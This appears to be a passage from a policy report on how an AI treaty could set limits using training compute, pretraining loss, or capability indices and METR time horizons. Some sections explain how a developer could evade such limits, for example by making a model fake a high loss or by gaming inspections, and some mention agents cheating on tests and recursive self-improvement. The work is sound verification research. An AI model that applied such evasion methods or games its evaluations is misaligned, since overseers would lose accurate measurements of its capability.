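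A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing the compute budget differently between parameters and training text. Guidance from 2020 recommended putting most of any increase in compute into more parameters. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. The older guidance wastes little compute at the small scales it was based on, but more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, without training models to test it.

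They then extended the results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The gains at that scale multiply together, so the table gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes examined | 2.6 | 12% |
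| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed log gain. The total gain is equivalent to a 2.1-fold improvement a year, but it is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data may explain part of the difference.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The researchers fitted their curves to tiny models and extended them by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. Even the 29-fold gap depends on a short extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss, several times more than the largest LSTM run probably used. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than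 large transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The study didn't test data or any methods introduced after 2023. It is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but weak evidence of how large those gains are in modern training runs.

### Problems with a fixed conversion factor

If an algorithm's gain grows with scale, inspectors who measure it on small models will underestimate it for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a sparse design with a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Suppose a party uses this design for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP under a limit of 10^24. Inspectors who apply the factor of 1.1 from small tests would calculate an effective compute of 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit. But if the logarithm of the gain rises steadily between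 the two points, the true factor is about 2.9, and the effective compute of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the limit.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of sparse transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2, so progress measured against dense transformers is zero. A state could cite the first figure to argue for lowering the limit rapidly, or the second to argue for leaving it unchanged.

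Scale dependence could also help a treaty. If much of the past gain came from using a few inventions at larger scales, a cap on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the historical rates would overstate how fast the cap loses its effect. Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain since 2012 at 10^16 FLOP may be only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year.

A cap may help less than this. Epoch AI points out that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily. Davidson argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months, in which case growth in scale would inflate their figures only slightly. Scale also doesn't easily explain the catch-up estimates, because they track models that reach the same level with less and less compute. Some of those models may be efficient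 because of distillation, though, and a treaty that left existing models in use would not prevent that.

### What a treaty body would need

An inspectorate could test methods directly instead of relying on a yearly average. It would first need a reference method, including the exact training text, and a model trained with that method at the operation limit. Inspectors would then train models with a new method, using more operations each time, until one matched the reference model. The number of operations used for that model would be the limit for the new method.

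This procedure measures the gain at the scale that matters and requires no run above 10^24 FLOP. Calculating the effective compute of a new model trained at the limit would be harder. If the gain were 27, inspectors would have to train a reference model with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which the treaty forbids. Adjusting the limit is therefore more practical than adjusting the count.

The results would go into a conversion table with a separate limit for each method. Because the gains from separate techniques don't multiply, each entry would have to cover a complete combination of techniques. Ten optional techniques can be combined in 1,024 ways, so inspectors could not test every combination in advance. Multiplying the separate gains would be quicker, but in the LSTM comparison it would have made the new limit 2.7 times too strict. A list of approved methods, like MIRI's, would keep the table short.

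The parties would also have to agree on when two models match. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how the choice of test and target score affected early estimates for image recognition. Old methods can reach an easy target by using more compute, so the gain looks small, but they may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. The kind of test matters too. In Patel and Han's experiments, models trained on a varied collection of text that included scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages, probably because the tests were mostly questions in ordinary English.

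Secrecy is the greatest obstacle, because inspectors would need access to a developer's code and data to confirm that it used the same method in the official comparison and in its real training run. Without that check, a party could use a mediocre recipe for the comparison, receive a generous limit, and then train its real model with a better one. If cheating were not a concern, inspectors would in principle need to know only how much compute the developer used and how well the model performed, and the developer could keep its recipe to itself.

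METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, saw confidential evidence of how fast Anthropic's research was advancing. Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative cut from the published version, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". A treaty inspectorate might get similar access, but the other parties would have to accept its conversion factors without seeing the reasons for them. Even an unexplained entry in the table could help a rival, because a large gain would show that a much better method exists.

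## Can pretraining loss compare models from different developers?

To correct an operation count, inspectors have to know how good a developer's method is. They could instead measure what the training achieved, using the loss of the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before post-training. This pretraining loss reflects the combined effect of compute, architecture and data, so nobody has to estimate how much each contributed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set limits on frontier models.

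### Loss per token and bits per byte

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probabilities p that it gave to the tokens that actually followed:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

This quantity is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^loss. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

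A page of study notes, *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, uses the phrase "the dog barks" as an example. A model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its loss is 1.169 and its perplexity is 3.22, roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words each time.

Both numbers are averages per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. A second model might split "barks" into "bark" and "s" and give the resulting four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8.

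| Measure | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole phrase | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Loss per token | 1.169 | 0.932 |
| Perplexity | 3.22 | 2.54 |
| Bits per byte | 0.389 | 0.414 |

The second model has the lower loss per token because the final "s" is easy to guess, but it predicts the phrase less well. To compare the two, researchers divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on how the model splits the text:

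bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A byte is a unit of computer storage. An English letter or space normally takes up one byte, so this phrase takes up 13. The measure also shows how far the model could compress the text. Stored normally, the phrase takes up 104 bits, but the first model could in principle encode it in about five bits.

### Pachocki's proposal

Developers use many techniques to give models particular skills. Pachocki argues that these techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of text. He therefore considers progress in prediction the key to understanding advances in AI.

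Under his proposal, as Kaplan of Anthropic summarises it, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The pace of development would then depend on the pace of safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that this left open how to measure their speed.

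OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its base models, starting with GPT-3.5. It tested them on the same sample of its own source code, which it had held out of their training data. The table gives losses reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the perplexity calculated from each.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
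| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

For a treaty, loss has several advantages over an operation count. Inspectors can test dense, sparse and looped models on the same text. A distilled model's loss reflects what it learned from its teacher, so inspectors don't have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to include. Better algorithms let developers reach a loss of 0.80 with fewer operations each year, but the parties would not have to adjust a limit on loss for this. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) similarly said that loss is a better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

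Loss is also available early and takes little compute to measure. Developers can forecast it from smaller runs and track it during training, so they can stop before they reach a limit. Measuring the loss of an 80-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The 100-task agent test described earlier could take 300 times as much.

Deciding where the limit should be is much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can report that a model at 0.76 produced important mathematics, but it learned this only after training the model. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and negotiators trying to rule out a particular capability would have to set the limit with a margin, as they would with FLOP.

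### The sharp fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain, whose analysis for METR appeared two days after Pachocki's post, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which means perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year and then by about 14 per cent. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation. METR puts the ratio between the two rates at four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

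The slower rate is an average over an uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the average rate would produce in three and a half years. It then barely changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. According to Thezvi, the new improvement began with GPT-5.3.

A faster fall is surprising because each further reduction of the same size normally takes more compute than the last. Suppose OpenAI's losses followed the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers, with the same exponent of 0.093 but a minimum loss of 0.5. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 would take about 7 times as much compute, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would take about 52 times as much, although both reductions are 0.08. The true minimum is unknown, but the pattern would be similar for any minimum below 0.68. Equal reductions in loss can therefore require very different increases in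 compute, and they need not bring equal gains in capability.

The cause of the fall affects how often a treaty body would have to review its limits. OpenAI's figure would fall from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five months at the recent rate, but would take nearly three years at the earlier rate.

One explanation for the steep rate is that OpenAI scaled up pre-training late. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to do so for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its problems, OpenAI could have applied its accumulated research and used its larger stock of chips for several bigger runs in succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that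 the largest training runs take three to four months, so the timing is plausible. On this account, the steep rate would partly reflect catching up and might not last. gw treats this as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives some support to both sides. Techkoll reports that, in METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That pattern fits a delay specific to OpenAI, but such a delay would not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

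The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artefact of how the company measured it, as Toby Ord suspects. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. If the loss had a standard deviation of 2 from token to token and the errors were independent, a sample of 10,000 tokens would give a standard error of 0.02, almost a year's progress at the old rate. With a million tokens, it would be 0.002. Using the same text for every model cancels much of this error when comparing them.

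A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would not cancel out. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published values may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, enough to hide about two years of progress at the old rate. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the loss in bits per byte.

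### Capability gained after pre-training

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of pacing would have to make up for them. He wants pacing to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, from proceeding without human oversight.

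One objection to this measure is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, but barely changed loss. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki writes in a post that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

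For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 reportedly had similar pretraining losses, so a loss limit that allowed GPT-4o would have allowed o3 as well. But GPT-4o reportedly scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI has estimated that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference would equal about 16 months of progress.

Over longer periods, too, improvements in loss and capability have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, attributes this acceleration to OpenAI's models and finds no such change at Anthropic until late 2025. Yet OpenAI's loss was almost flat in 2024. When it fell sharply in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from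 METR showed a matching break in trend, although METR had thought one might occur.

In a research note on 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible reason. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and the balance between this ability and loss has varied among OpenAI's models. Models can use tokens flexibly on both indices, so better use of tokens can raise a score with little change in loss. Techkoll says METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation is consistent with Ruiloba Portilla's data on run-time computation.

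Ivanov, who worked on the question at the research group Aether, estimated how much capability a loss limit would leave free to grow. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model on recent text, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of this kind:

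index score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast. Ivanov concludes that, if the result holds for the leading companies' models, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

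After three years under such a cap, scores would be about 21 points higher, nearly the reported difference between GPT-4o and o3. They could rise faster, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into post-training and longer reasoning. But post-training might raise scores less if base models stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure how far the result would hold under a real cap, since no company in the sample was working under one.

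Researchers can sometimes predict test results without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, related accuracy on several common tests directly to the training budget. When the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy well. A developer could use such a curve to predict when a run would reach a given score, but inspectors could not assume the same curve for another developer's model, which may have been trained with a different ratio.

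### Models without a comparable loss

Loss is easiest to compare when every developer first trains a base model on text and then starts a separate post-training stage. But a developer could mix worked examples into pretraining, or alternate between predicting text and reinforcement learning. It could then declare any saved version to be the "base model", including an early one with a higher loss. A treaty could avoid this by applying the limit to the lowest loss of any version saved during training, but inspectors would need a complete set of those versions.

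Looped models have a well-defined loss, but it can depend on how many times they repeat the loop. A model tested with two passes and used with eight may predict text better in use than in the test, so inspectors would have to try different numbers of passes and take the lowest loss. If looped models are weaker at recalling facts than at reasoning, a test on varied text could also understate their capability, because much of the loss on such text comes from names, dates and other facts.

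Text diffusion models are a harder case. Instead of writing one token after another, they start with a passage that is masked or scrambled and improve many positions at once over several steps. They can reach the same passage by an enormous number of routes, and calculating its exact probability would mean adding up all of them. Researchers therefore calculate an upper bound:

true loss ≤ calculated bound

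An upper bound on loss can make a model look less capable than it is, which favours the developer. If a treaty forbade losses below 0.70 and a diffusion model had a bound of 0.74, its true loss could be a permitted 0.73 or a forbidden 0.69. For models that fill in masked tokens, inspectors could reveal the text from left to right and record the probability of each next token. That gives an exact loss for that order, but the model may do better in another. The parties could instead set a higher threshold for models that report only a bound, though they would have to guess how large the gap between the bound and the true loss usually is.

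Systems that do not produce text have no loss on text. Examples include AlphaGo Zero, the Tiny Recursive Model, and programs that predict the shape of proteins or control a robot. Many have a loss of their own, but an average error in predicting Go moves cannot be compared with one in predicting source code. Models that handle text, images and sound can be tested on text alone, but this leaves out what they learned from images and sound. A treaty that used loss would therefore need separate rules for specialised systems that its parties considered dangerous.

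### Faking a high loss

On most tests, developers benefit from high scores, so evaluators worry that they will train on the answers. If a treaty set a minimum loss, a developer trying to evade it would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Having the test text in the training data would lower the measured loss, which would not help that developer but could push an honest developer's model below the limit.

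A developer who wants to cheat can easily raise a model's loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Less conspicuously, a developer could make a model give half of its probability to nonsense tokens at every step. This would halve each real token's probability and add ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5. Software that discarded the nonsense tokens would restore the original model exactly.

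Inspectors could remove crude distortions by briefly training a copy of the model on similar text before the test. They could also look for a mismatch between a high loss and good results on other tests. Neither check would prove that the model could not do better, so a high loss is weak evidence that it complies with a limit. A low loss does show that the model predicts text at least that well.

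If the parties tested models only on legal opinions, a developer could also make its model score worse by leaving legal texts out of training, while keeping the model's other skills. Ord's related objection to OpenAI's graph is that recent models train more on code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov's results suggest that a broad test reduces this problem. He measured loss on three collections (web pages, code and miscellaneous text), each drawn from three datasets. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result held whichever one he used, but losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely.

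### Adapting the proposal for states

Pachocki's proposal is for companies that set their own limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the field will agree on common limits, and links the idea to a White House accord in which AI companies promised to develop safety standards. For limits that companies set themselves, it may be enough at first for each company to measure its own models. Thezvi thinks the changes within one company's series of models matter most, so it would be acceptable if outsiders could not yet compare companies. States that set one limit for all parties would need a single scale, which the published figures do not provide. OpenAI and Anthropic used different texts, and METR says their values cannot be compared directly.

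The parties would first need a common test text. OpenAI's source code is unsuitable because the company would have to show it to its rivals, and OpenAI's models may predict code in the company's style better than other developers' models do. New text written after all the models finished training would be fairer, and Ivanov used only text of this kind. The parties would have to replace it regularly and retest some older models to link the new scale to the old.

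They would then have to agree on the mix of languages. Bits per byte is not comparable across languages, since a common Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter one. Every model would have to predict the same texts, and the weight of each language could decide the ranking. Suppose an American model scores 0.50 bits per byte on the English texts and 0.70 on the Chinese ones, while a Chinese model scores 0.60 and 0.58. With equal weights, the Chinese model is slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.60. If English counts for 70 per cent, the American model is better, at 0.56 against 0.59. The category weights in the US Army's scores for ground forces had the same effect. Separate limits for each language would avoid the need for weights but give developers more ways to adjust their training data.

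A company can calculate its own loss, but a rival state would want to know that the result came from the declared model. Inspectors need the probability of every token in the test, although the treaty requires only the combined total. The test would have to keep the individual probabilities confidential because they would help a rival distil the model. Even the total is of some use to rivals. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, and governments may be less willing to accept that than OpenAI was.

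The condition for moving to the next limit would also be difficult. A company can decide for itself whether it understands and monitors its models well enough to continue, but two governments would need to agree on a test for this, and each would have to let the other see how its developers monitor their most advanced systems.

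## Can test scores place unlike systems on one scale?

All language models take in questions and return answers, so inspectors can give the same test to dense, sparse, looped and diffusion models without knowing how any of them works. Tests also detect skills that a model gained after pre-training, which a limit on loss would miss.

The next table shows the training compute of three models and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, taken from a table Epoch AI compiled in December 2025.

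| Model | Training FLOP | Index score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 127.7 | 114.7 to 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 139.3 | 135.2 to 141.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10^24 | 139.6 | 134.5 to 142.7 |

Llama took eight to ten times as much computation to train as the other two but scored about 12 points lower. It is older, dense and not trained to reason at length. A treaty that counted only training FLOP would treat the weakest of the three as the most dangerous.

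### Joining different tests

No single test can distinguish between models across the whole range of capability. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on the mathematics test FrontierMath. Two strong models would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. An April 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI notes that there is no obvious way to compare scores on different tests.

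Ho and colleagues dealt with this by giving each model a capability and each test a difficulty on the same scale:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ produces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A test with a steep slope separates models well, but only within a narrow range of capability. The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different exams. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

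To find a model's capability from one score, they can turn the formula round:

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 nano scored 8 per cent on FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 19 per cent. The log-odds of these scores are −2.44 and −1.45, a difference of 0.99. Epoch AI puts the two models at 138.8 and 142.0 on its index, which implies a slope of about 0.32 per index point. Mini also scored 78 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics. Suppose a third model has taken only that test and scored 50 per cent, which is 1.27 lower in log-odds. If the slope is the same, the third model is 1.27 / 0.32, or about 4 points, below mini. That places it at about 138, just below nano, although the two have no test in common.

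This calculation finds the slope from a single pair of models. Epoch AI instead estimates all the slopes, difficulties and capabilities together, and requires at least four test results for each model.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's published *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 index points. Since the zero is arbitrary, a model with 150 points is not 15 per cent more capable than one with 130.

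A treaty would need reference models that every party can keep and run. Both current reference models belong to American companies, which could withdraw them. The parties would also have to freeze the score calculation, because new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. GPT-5 nano has 138.8 points in one set of Epoch AI's data and 139.8 in another.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. These two leaders score further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 scored above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scale now extends well beyond the two models that define it.

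Confidence intervals are wide enough to matter when a score is near a limit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in the December 2025 table, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6, so inspectors could not have told whether it complied with a limit of 150. The interval spans six points, which is more than four months of progress at the rate of 16.6 points a year.

### The length of task a model can complete

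An index score has no meaning outside the index, whereas METR's time horizon is in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The fitted curve has the same shape as before, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

chance of success = σ(slope × ln(horizon / task length))

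With a slope of 1 and a four-hour horizon, an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes to do them. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then chooses tools and settings for the agent on a small practice set, runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, and checks the results for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

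*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates were based on a set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

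The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of 15 to 18 hours. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a system has crossed a limit set in hours.

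### The budget at which people overtake an agent

In July 2026 METR proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems where a solution can always be improved further. It is the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on budgets below the horizon and worse on budgets above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. Answers from two frequent contributors implied that each 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that work costs $2,400, and METR used $2,500 as its estimate. It then ran six agents, which started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and counted the cost of their experiments as well as their tokens.

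The estimated horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found none when it retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At $2,500 per 1 per cent, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of 1.2 per cent, or about one second. The horizons are small compared with what people have already spent on the problem. METR calls its estimate of the human cost highly uncertain.

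For a treaty, this measure has the advantage of including the budget, which the time horizon only partly specifies. But it depends on prices. If engineers in one country cost half as much as in another, the same agent would have a shorter horizon there, so the parties would have to agree on standard wages and chip prices. The measure also stops working once agents do better than people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross.

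### Capabilities that are harder to measure

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress continued on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding.

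Part of the difficulty is cost. To time five people on a task that takes a month, or about 160 hours, METR would have to pay for 800 hours of work. At $150 an hour, timing people on thirty such tasks would cost $3.6 million, and developers would probably release new models before the work was finished. Tasks that require judgement also need expert graders, who may disagree.

METR's pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied on less standardised evidence. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on the model's results on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on what Anthropic said in a questionnaire and an interview. It thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. An inspector from a rival state would have more trouble accepting a developer's own answers.

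### Whether the units are equal

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This linearity depends on the choice of curve. On any test where the curve has a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit, as does a rise from 50 to 73 or from 73 to 88. A different S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and rank the models in almost the same order, but give different distances between them.

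Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal gains in capability either. Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The two measures can make the same progress look different. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. If the relationship still held, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 24 points above GPT-5, would have a time horizon of about 64 hours, compared with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. That is four times the length at which METR's warning applied, so the older set of tasks could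 not have confirmed it.

A fixed limit requires only that scores rank systems correctly, since inspectors just have to decide whether a system is above or below it. Unequal units are a greater problem for rules about the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such rule in Anthropic's safety policy. Its threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 and cites progress on the index as part of the evidence. A doubling in points per year is a doubling in the pace of capability growth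 only if a point represents the same gain at 170 as at 140.

Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in the general index, the time horizon and a mathematics index, all of which rely heavily on mathematics or programming. It found none in WeirdML, a test that gives systems five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for that test. A party accused of advancing too fast under a pacing agreement could cite the WeirdML result in its defense.

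### Equal scores and unequal skills

A single score works because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. For tests with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average. Some of the remaining variation reflects real differences in skill. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

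Such differences matter if one of the skills is dangerous. Suppose two models both have a general score of 155, but one performs on hacking tests like a typical model at 165 and the other like one at 145. On a hacking test with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.15, the first would score 82 per cent and the second 18 per cent. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low general scores. The Tiny Recursive Model, which solves puzzles but cannot write text, would not have enough results for a general score.

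Time horizons have the same weakness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the subject and the group of people used for comparison. METR expects horizons to vary over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

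### Tests that wear out

A test stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. In early 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at its release was 13.4 per cent. By April 2026 it was 44.7 per cent, according to Understanding AI, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted only 14 months. The best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

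The formula exaggerates small differences near the top of a test. A rise from 97 to 98 per cent adds about ten times as much to a model's estimated capability as a rise from 50 to 51, so a few faulty questions can shift the estimate considerably. A similar problem affects low scores on very hard tests. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new tests because few models have done well on them.

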